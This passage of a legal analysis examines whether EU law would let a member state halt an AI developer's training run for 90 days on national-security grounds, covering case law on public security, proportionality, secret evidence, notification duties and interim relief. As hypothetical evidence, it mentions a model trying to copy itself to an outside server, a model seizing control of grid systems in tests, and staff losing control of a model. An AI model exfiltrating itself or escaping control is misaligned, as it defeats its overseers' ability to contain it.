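The company's expert might also accept that AI will keep improving quickly, but argue that an AI that writes excellent code will not necessarily be able to take over the direction of research. Code can be tested, but it is much harder to check whether a research decision was right. This argument would help the company less if the government had evidence that AI was already directing research at the company.

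A forecast of when powerful AI will arrive does not show that people will lose control of it. Even if the judge believed the government's expert, the government would still have to explain why a very capable model would be dangerous and why this company could not contain it.

The Court's reference to concrete circumstances suggests a middle standard, under which a danger is "foreseeable" only if facts that exist today make it plausible without too many further assumptions. Requiring that the harm be likely by a certain date seems too strict, because a state could then do nothing about a 10% chance of a catastrophe. But if it were enough that informed people could describe how the harm might happen, almost any disaster would qualify.

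On that reading, expert agreement would be neither necessary nor sufficient for the government to win. Even if every forecaster expected dangerous AI within two years, that would be a prediction about the whole industry. A single technical report showing that the company's own model had tried to copy itself to an outside server would help the government more, even if experts disagreed about its significance. Evidence that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research would likewise count most if the government had halted that laboratory, and would only be background if it had halted another company.

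*National Security and New Forms of Surveillance* suggests that the two kinds of security in the Court's case law may differ in timing. A threat to national security is present or foreseeable, while the risks to public security are general and permanent. The article questions whether anyone can draw this line reliably when security risks change so fast. Still, the distinction suggests that a government should present a specific threat, such as "This run will reach a level in March at which the company's own tests predict that it cannot control the model", rather than a general and permanent risk, such as "Advanced AI might destroy society one day". A specific threat also fits much better with an order that lasts 90 days.

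Governments often describe dangers in terms that weaken a national security claim. According to Prabu and Wisniak, the French parliament's intelligence committee called foreign interference an "omnipresent and lasting threat" when France extended its algorithmic surveillance. Even if that is true, it sounds much like the permanent risk that the Court does not count as national security.

### Technological sovereignty

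A government might also stop a developer to protect its technological sovereignty, meaning its ability to control the technology the country depends on. For example, it might fear that the company's foreign owner will move the model and the researchers abroad. Governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of sovereignty. Prabu and Wisniak note that France has founded a National Institute for Assessing and Securing AI and explicitly linked AI development to national security.

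This ground is the weakest of the three. The Court's definition includes economic structures, but only if they are fundamental and the destabilisation would be serious. Losing a promising company to another country would not seriously destabilise most economies. The Court has also long refused to let states restrict the Treaty freedoms for purely economic reasons, so a government that wanted its own industry to win the AI race could not justify the order by calling that aim public security.

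Protecting sovereignty could count as national security if dependence on the developer were itself dangerous. If hospitals, banks and the power grid ran on one company's model, a foreign state that controlled the company could threaten to switch it off. The government's fear would then resemble Ireland's fear of running out of fuel in *Campus Oil*. But a halt order would be a strange remedy, because it would cause the shutdown the government feared. An order that kept the model running under domestic control, like the Dutch minister's order to Nexperia, would fit the aim much better.

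The French courts might be more sympathetic. The Conseil d'État counted industrial espionage and attempts to poach experts among the threats that justified data retention. But it assessed these alongside terrorism and did not hold that the loss of technology would have been enough by itself.

### If the facts were different

If the developer worked only for its own country's defence ministry, it would have no customers in other member states. The freedom to provide services might then not apply, for the same reason that it did not help Ullens de Schooten, and the government might not need Article 4(2). If the company established a cross-border link through foreign investors, the government could compare its order to conscription much more convincingly than in the civilian case, because deciding which weapons to develop is part of deciding how to defend the country. If the company also supplied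 the armies of other member states, it would be exporting a service, and the government would probably argue that Article 346 TFEU allowed the order because the product was specifically military.

If a state took over the laboratory and then stopped the training, EU law would treat the takeover and the stop differently. The Treaties let member states decide whether companies are publicly or privately owned, but in *Essent* (2013), a case about Dutch energy networks, the Court held that ownership rules are still subject to the Treaty freedoms. A takeover would therefore need a justification if it affected an owner from another member state. The Charter would also normally require compensation, because the owner would lose the whole company.

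If the state owned the laboratory, stopping the run would be a decision about the state's own work, and there would be no private developer to complain of a restriction. Under *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde*, however, public ownership would not put everything the laboratory did outside EU law. If the state kept selling the model to businesses, it would have to follow the same EU rules as any other seller.

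The security services might cut the laboratory's power themselves instead of ordering it to stop. This would have mattered greatly in the telecoms cases, because the ePrivacy Directive does not cover what the state does by its own means. It may matter much less under the Treaty freedoms, which apply to a state's own actions as well as its orders. In 1997 the Court even held France liable for doing too little to stop farmers who were attacking lorries and destroying produce from other member states. If a state can breach a freedom by failing to act, it can presumably also breach one by cutting off a laboratory's power. It would also be odd if a government could avoid judicial review by using force instead of issuing an order.

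A court might still hesitate to apply the freedoms to a secret operation by an intelligence service against an imminent danger. Such an operation is close to the core of national security that the Court has left to the states, and no judgment has settled whether the freedoms apply to it. The government's position would be weaker if it made the electricity company disconnect the laboratory, because it would then be imposing a duty on a second private business.

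If the state only withdrew its own contracts, the company could keep training with other customers' money, and most of the dispute would concern national contract law. EU procurement rules might still apply if the government also excluded the company from future tenders, as in the Lithuanian cases. Losing a contract could stop a training run in practice, for example if the company was using a state-owned supercomputer. But under *Dory*, a heavy loss does not by itself bring a decision within EU law, and a government is usually freer to stop helping a company than to forbid its work.

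### What the national security label changes

In these variants, whether EU law applies depends on who acts, whether the work is civilian or military, and whether the business crosses a border. The severity of the danger makes little difference, so a government that feared the end of civilisation would get the same answer about the same order as one that feared a week of blackouts.

The gravity of the danger matters at the next stage, when a court decides how much the state may do. States had more room in the data cases and in *B.K.*, on soldiers' working hours, because national security was at stake. But the Court of Justice of the European Union wrote in the heading of its press release on *Elisa Eesti* that measures to protect national security "must still be proportionate under EU law".

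The national security label therefore probably affects how much discretion a government has more than whether EU law applies. This is an inference from cases about data, soldiers and telecoms equipment. No court has decided how much further a state may restrict the freedom to provide services when it proves a threat to national security rather than only to public security. The same Treaty exception covers both, so the label could only strengthen the state's case under that exception.

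If this is right, a government should plead public security as well, even if it is confident that the danger threatens the nation. Doing so would not weaken its position on the scope of EU law, and it would still have a justification if the judges thought its evidence too general to support a national security claim. A government that invokes national security too freely may also lose credibility in its own courts. Spain cited national security when it refused to release the source code of BOSCO, a system that decides who gets help with electricity bills. Prabu and Wisniak report that the Spanish Supreme Court rejected this argument in 2025 and ordered the government to give access to the code.

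## What would the government have to prove, and who would check?

If EU law applies to the 90-day halt order, the government must prove to a national judge that the order is justified. An order based on a clear law and on evidence about one model would have a good chance of being upheld. The Court of Justice would almost certainly not rule before the order expired, so the developer's best protection would be a judge in its own country who can act within days.

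### A law that companies can foresee

A minister needs a power in national law, and EU law limits how vague that power can be. The leading case concerns a French law on foreign investment. Most foreigners could invest freely, but needed the economy minister's prior permission if their investment might threaten public policy, public health or public security. Permission was automatic if the minister did not object within a month. A Scientology association in Paris and a Scientology trust in Britain asked the prime minister to repeal the system, then challenged his refusal.

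In *Association Eglise de scientologie de Paris* (2000), the CJEU accepted that a state may sometimes require investors to get permission in advance, because dangerous investments are hard to trace and block once the money has entered the country. But the French law did not specify the circumstances in which investors needed permission, so they could not know the extent of their rights. The Court held that this breached the principle of legal certainty, and it did not have to consider whether Scientology's money was dangerous.

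A copied AI model is at least as hard to recover as money, so the judgment's reasoning supports acting before a release. But a law that lets a minister stop "any activity that endangers national security" has much the same defect as the French law in that case.

The government would probably fail if it replied that a halt order names one company and sets out what it must do, whereas French investors had to work out for themselves whether they needed permission. In *AGET Iraklis* (2016), a Greek cement maker needed the authorities' approval for mass redundancies and received an individual refusal. The Court still objected that the criteria, such as conditions in the labour market, were too general for employers to know when the authorities might refuse.

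A law on AI could list the events that allow a halt, such as a failed test for dangerous capabilities, the theft of a model, or a model's attempt to copy itself to an outside server. It could also include some open-ended wording to cover dangers that parliament did not foresee. A government that relied on an old emergency statute might lose despite good evidence because of the statute's wording.

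### The threat and the aim

The CJEU interprets the public security exception strictly, so the government would have to prove a genuine and sufficiently serious threat, which Hungary could not do in *Xella*.

Evidence about a new AI model will often be incomplete, and the closest guidance comes from food law. Denmark used to ban foods with added vitamins and minerals unless its population needed those nutrients. In *Commission v Denmark* (2003), the Court accepted that a state may act before scientists have settled whether a risk is real. But the state must first assess the risk in detail, using the most reliable data available, and a purely hypothetical risk is not enough. Denmark lost because its ban did not distinguish between the nutrients or the levels of risk.

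The Court developed this precautionary approach for health and the environment, and it is unclear whether the Court would extend it to public security. If it did, the government would need a written assessment of what the model did in tests, how reliable the tests were and how harm could follow. It would not have to show that a catastrophe was likely. The government should complete the assessment before it issues the order, because a judge may well distrust one that officials wrote after the company sued.

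Purely economic aims cannot justify an order to stop, so internal papers showing that the government wanted to give a domestic competitor time to catch up would badly damage its case. So would unequal treatment. In *Hartlauer* (2009), Austria made new dental clinics show that patients needed them but exempted group practices that offered the same services. The Court held that a measure is suitable only if the state pursues its aim consistently. The same reasoning would count against a government that halted a foreign-owned laboratory but let an equally dangerous domestic one continue.

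### If training moves abroad

A halt in one country may achieve little if the company can rent chips in another. Because the company is established on the state's territory, the minister could forbid it to continue the run anywhere, but the order would not bind a foreign parent company or a competitor.

A measure is suitable if it makes a real contribution to reducing a danger, even if it doesn't remove it. Whether a halt does so depends on what the government wants to achieve in the 90 days. If it fears that this model will escape from a badly secured data centre, other companies' progress is irrelevant. If it needs time to repair a weakness in the power grid that the model can exploit, a delay helps only while nobody else offers an equally capable model. If it wants to slow AI development worldwide, stopping one company for three months would do very little unless several governments acted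 together.

The order might increase the danger by driving the work to a country with less supervision. To prevent this, the minister could also forbid the company from sending the model's files abroad, but the government would have to justify that restriction too.

### Milder steps

A halt is necessary only if no less restrictive measure would protect the public equally well. In June 2026 the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, applied this test to the Commission's demands for internal messages at the French media groups Vivendi and Lagardère. According to ACA-Europe's *Monthly Case Law Digest June 2026* (2026), the court considered whether milder means could achieve the aim "just as effectively". A less restrictive measure that leaves much of the danger in place therefore does not make a halt unnecessary.

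The government bears the burden of proof. But in a 2009 case about Italy's ban on motorcycles towing trailers, the Court held that a state need not prove that no other conceivable measure would work, so the government would mainly have to address the obvious alternatives.

One option is a compute cap, which limits how much computing power the company may use but lets it continue with smaller projects. A cap works if the danger comes from making the model larger, but not if the model is already dangerous. It also becomes less effective if the company gets more out of the same chips.

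Another option is to delay the release while training continues. This works well against misuse by customers, but it does nothing about the risk that spies could steal the model, or staff could lose control of it, before release.

The company's best suggestion would probably be inspection by government experts, who would work inside the laboratory and could stop the run if they saw agreed warning signs. The company would lose little time, and the government would learn more than it could from outside. But the experts would have to understand the system and react quickly enough. If the company's own staff cannot tell what the model is doing, inspectors may not be able to either.

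A cap combined with inspection might achieve most of what a halt would. The government will often answer that it had no time to arrange this, which is convincing in the first week but much less so in the tenth. A prudent minister would therefore review the order after perhaps 30 days and replace it with inspection if inspectors were ready by then.

### The burden on the company

Even a necessary order must not burden the company excessively. A court would probably accept three months of idle chips and lost sales to prevent a national blackout, but it would be less willing to accept those losses if the government could describe the danger only in general terms.

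The Charter leads to much the same assessment. A limit on a Charter right must have a sufficiently clear legal basis, respect the essence of the right, serve a recognised general interest and be proportionate. The freedom to conduct a business gives a company fairly weak protection. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), the Court upheld an EU rule requiring a broadcaster with exclusive football rights to share short news extracts with its competitors for no more than the cost of giving them access. It held that public authorities may limit this freedom in many ways. An order with no end date comes closer to taking away the right itself than a 90-day halt, which leaves the business in existence.

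Under Advocate General Ćapeta's approach in *Elisa Eesti*, the right to property would entitle the company to compensation for a lawful order only if the burden was disproportionately heavy. A small company that had broken no rule, received no warning and went bankrupt during the 90 days would have a good claim. A law that promised compensation in such cases would also make the order easier to defend.

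Damages for an unlawful order follow different rules. In *Brasserie du Pêcheur* (1996), the Court set three conditions: the state must have breached a rule that gives rights to individuals, the breach must be sufficiently serious, and it must have directly caused the loss. A government that acted in good faith on an unsettled point of law might avoid paying, but it would struggle to argue that the law was unsettled if it had refused to give any reasons.

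### A tight order and a vague one

The same halt could pass or fail depending on how the minister wrote it.

| | An order likely to pass | An order likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A published law that lists the grounds for a halt | A general power to protect the nation |
| Threat | Tests showed that this model can take over the power grid's control systems | "Advanced AI is dangerous" |
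| Aim | Time to repair those systems | Security, "technological leadership" and the national interest |
| Scope | One training run and the release of one model | All the company's AI work |
| Duration | 90 days, with a review after 30 | Until further notice |
| Milder steps | Reasons why a cap, a delayed release or inspection would not be enough | No mention |
| Burden | The company may use its chips for other work and keep selling older models | No exceptions, even for safety research |
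| Judicial review | A summary of the reasons, and a judge with access to the full file | "The reasons are secret" |

The vague order would probably fail on its legal basis, before the judge considered whether AI was dangerous. The tight order could still fail if the judge found that inspectors were available and would have been enough. The judge might also uphold the halt on training but not the ban on release, or the reverse, because each restriction needs its own justification.

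### Secret evidence

If the government learned of the danger from an informant or a foreign intelligence service, it won't want to show the company its file. But the company probably knows the model better than anyone else, so keeping the allegations from it makes mistakes harder to correct.

The basic rules come from the case of ZZ, the man whom Britain refused to readmit. Two special advocates, lawyers who could see the secret material, represented him in closed hearings. Once they had seen it, they could not discuss the case with him without the tribunal's permission. The tribunal acknowledged that ZZ had learned little of the case against him, and nothing about the critical issues. In its 2013 judgment the CJEU set out how a national court must proceed:

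1. The authority must prove that disclosure would harm state security, and the court may not presume that it would.
2. The court examines all the grounds and evidence independently.
3. If secrecy is not justified and the authority still refuses to disclose the material, the court judges the decision only on what the person has seen.
4. If secrecy is justified, the court considers how far it reduces the value of the hidden evidence.
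5. In every case, the person must learn the essence of the grounds.

The last rule covers the reasons for the decision (the grounds), but not all the evidence behind them. A state may withhold evidence if disclosing it would endanger someone's life or reveal how its agencies investigate.

In *protectus*, the Court of Justice of the European Union applied these rules to a company. Slovakia's security authority had openly cited a criminal investigation and unusual payments, but also relied on classified documents. It later agreed to show the company's lawyer two of them and withheld the rest to protect its sources. The Court held that giving a lawyer access was not enough if the authority could refuse it without consequences and the lawyer could not tell the client what the documents contained. The company had lost only the chance to bid for certain classified contracts, so a developer that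 had to stop its main project should get at least the same protection if EU law applies.

Under the judgment, an authority with several grounds may also rely in court on only some of them and disclose the essence of only those. The judge then ignores the rest. A minister could drop the informant's report and defend the halt order on the test results alone, if they were strong enough.

The Court restated the rule on 16 July 2026 in *Bukla*. The case concerned a former professional footballer who had lived in Hungary since 2005 with a Hungarian partner and, later, their two children. A security agency considered him a threat but gave no reasons. The immigration authority, which had to follow the agency's opinion, rejected his application for a settlement permit, then ordered him to leave and banned him for ten years. According to the CJEU's *EU citizenship* (2026), an authority may not issue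 such an order based solely on a binding opinion without reasons, and must be able to examine the person's circumstances and whether its decision is proportionate. Hungary also let a public prosecutor see the file, but this was not enough because the prosecutor could not pass anything on to the footballer.

*Bukla* concerned family members of EU citizens, but the Court based its judgment partly on the general right to an effective remedy. A minister who halted a training run because of a one-line warning from an intelligence agency would probably make the same mistake as the Hungarian authority. Under the judgment, national courts must be able to disregard evidence that the state refuses to disclose, but they need not be able to declassify documents.

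It is still uncertain how much "the essence" includes. Matevžič, a lawyer at the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, which has spent seven years contesting such cases, reports that some people were given only a one-sentence explanation citing an offence in the criminal code. In several other cases, the agencies decided that the person was no longer a threat rather than explain why they had considered them one. An AI developer would need more than a statement that its model endangers national security to be able to answer the allegation. It would be enough for the government to say that, in tests in March, the model gained control of a copy of a grid operator's system, even if the details of the method were withheld.

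### Duties to notify

EU law sometimes requires a government to inform the Commission before restricting a service. Directive 2015/1535 requires states to send the Commission their draft technical regulations, including general rules aimed specifically at online services, and then wait three months. The wait is four months if the Commission or another state formally objects to a draft rule on services.

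The halt order is not a general rule, because it addresses one company. The law authorising it might be one if it was written for AI services, but the Court held in *CIA Security* (1996) that a provision does not count if it only empowers the authorities to make binding rules later. A law that dealt only with training might not count either, since a training run is not a service to a customer.

A state can skip the wait if serious and unforeseeable circumstances affecting public health or safety force it to legislate at once. It must still notify the draft and explain the urgency. In *CIA Security*, a company had sold a burglar alarm without the approval that Belgian law required. The Court held that national judges must not apply the approval rule because Belgium had failed to notify it. A developer could defeat a well-founded order in the same way if the order depended on a law that the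 state should have notified but did not.

The E-Commerce Directive of 2000 matters when the order comes from a state other than the one where the developer is established. Under Article 3 of the directive, an online service generally has to follow only its home state's rules. The Grand Chamber explained the exceptions in *WebGroup* on 16 June 2026. Two Czech companies had challenged French age checks for pornographic websites, and a French company had challenged a ban on alerting drivers to certain police checks. According to CJEU's *Information society services* (2026), France could restrict services from other member states to protect public policy or public security, if the restrictions were proportionate and targeted specific services. Except in urgent cases, before imposing a restriction, France had to ask the home state to act and then notify that state and the Commission of its plans.

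ACA-Europe adds that France could not apply a general criminal prohibition to foreign providers but could issue individual notices to named companies. A halt order addressed to one developer fits this rule better than a law against a whole class of models. The ban on alerting drivers was also limited in time and area, and the Court thought it appeared proportionate.

Article 3 would not restrict the developer's home state, so it would not affect the 90-day order as described. If the company were established in Ireland and France wanted its model offline, France would have to use Article 3's exception. In an emergency, France could act immediately, but it would have to notify Ireland and the Commission as soon as possible and explain the urgency. In *Airbnb Ireland* (2019), the Court held that a company can resist a restriction if the state failed to give the notice Article 3 required.

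Article 3 of the directive lists public security as a ground for restrictions, "including the safeguarding of national security and defence", so the EU legislature treated national security as part of public security. This weakens the argument that the Treaty's public security exceptions were never meant for threats to the nation.

### After the order takes effect

Suing does not usually stop a security order. The company would have to obey until a judge suspended it or the government withdrew it.

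EU law guarantees that a judge can grant interim relief, which protects a party until the case is decided. In *Factortame* (1990), Spanish-owned fishing companies challenged a British law that kept their boats off the British register. The British courts thought they could not issue a temporary injunction against the government. The Court of Justice held that they must disregard any national rule that stopped them from granting such relief to protect EU rights. National law sets the other conditions for relief, but it may not treat EU claims worse than similar domestic ones or make relief excessively difficult to obtain.

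A judge will normally consider the strength of the company's case and the harm a wrong interim decision could do. The company would mostly lose money, which damages can repair unless it goes bankrupt first. If the judge wrongly lifted the order, the harm might be irreversible. A judge is therefore unlikely to suspend the order completely where the government has serious evidence, but might more readily let the company use its chips for other projects or continue the run under inspection.

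The judge could also refer questions to the CJEU, but a reference does not by itself suspend the order. The CJEU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives these average durations for cases completed in 2025.

| Procedure | Average duration | Use against a halt order |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preliminary ruling | 16.9 months | Available |
| Expedited preliminary ruling | 7.4 months | Available if the Court agrees, which it rarely does |
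| Urgent preliminary ruling | 3.4 months | Not normally available: it covers borders, asylum, and police and judicial cooperation |
| Direct action, such as the Commission suing a state | 20 months | Available, after the Commission has given the state time to respond |

Even the urgent procedure takes longer than 90 days on average. In 2025 the CJEU granted four requests for the expedited procedure and refused 26. National proceedings add delay. Four years after suing over its Huawei equipment, Elisa was still waiting for an answer from the CJEU.

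The Commission can ask the Court for interim measures when it sues, and the Court can act very quickly. In July 2017 the Court provisionally ordered Poland to stop most logging in the Białowieża Forest, one week after the Commission had sued. But the Commission had sent its first formal letter more than a year earlier. The Commission would have to move much faster to help a developer within 90 days.

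A lower court can also decide the whole case without a reference to the Court of Justice. The developer should claim damages as well as annulment of the order, because otherwise the case may lose its purpose on day 91, and the Court of Justice does not answer questions that no longer matter to a real dispute.

A late judgment would still affect a second order. A government might be tempted to renew the halt every 90 days, or to withdraw it whenever a court was about to rule. Matevžič describes something like this in Hungary, where the immigration office withdrew a decision after a judge had tried to refer the case to the Court of Justice, and later adopted a similar one.

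National law could reduce this risk by requiring a judge to confirm every halt within a week and to approve any renewal on fresh evidence. A government might welcome such a rule, since an order that a judge had confirmed would be harder to challenge later.
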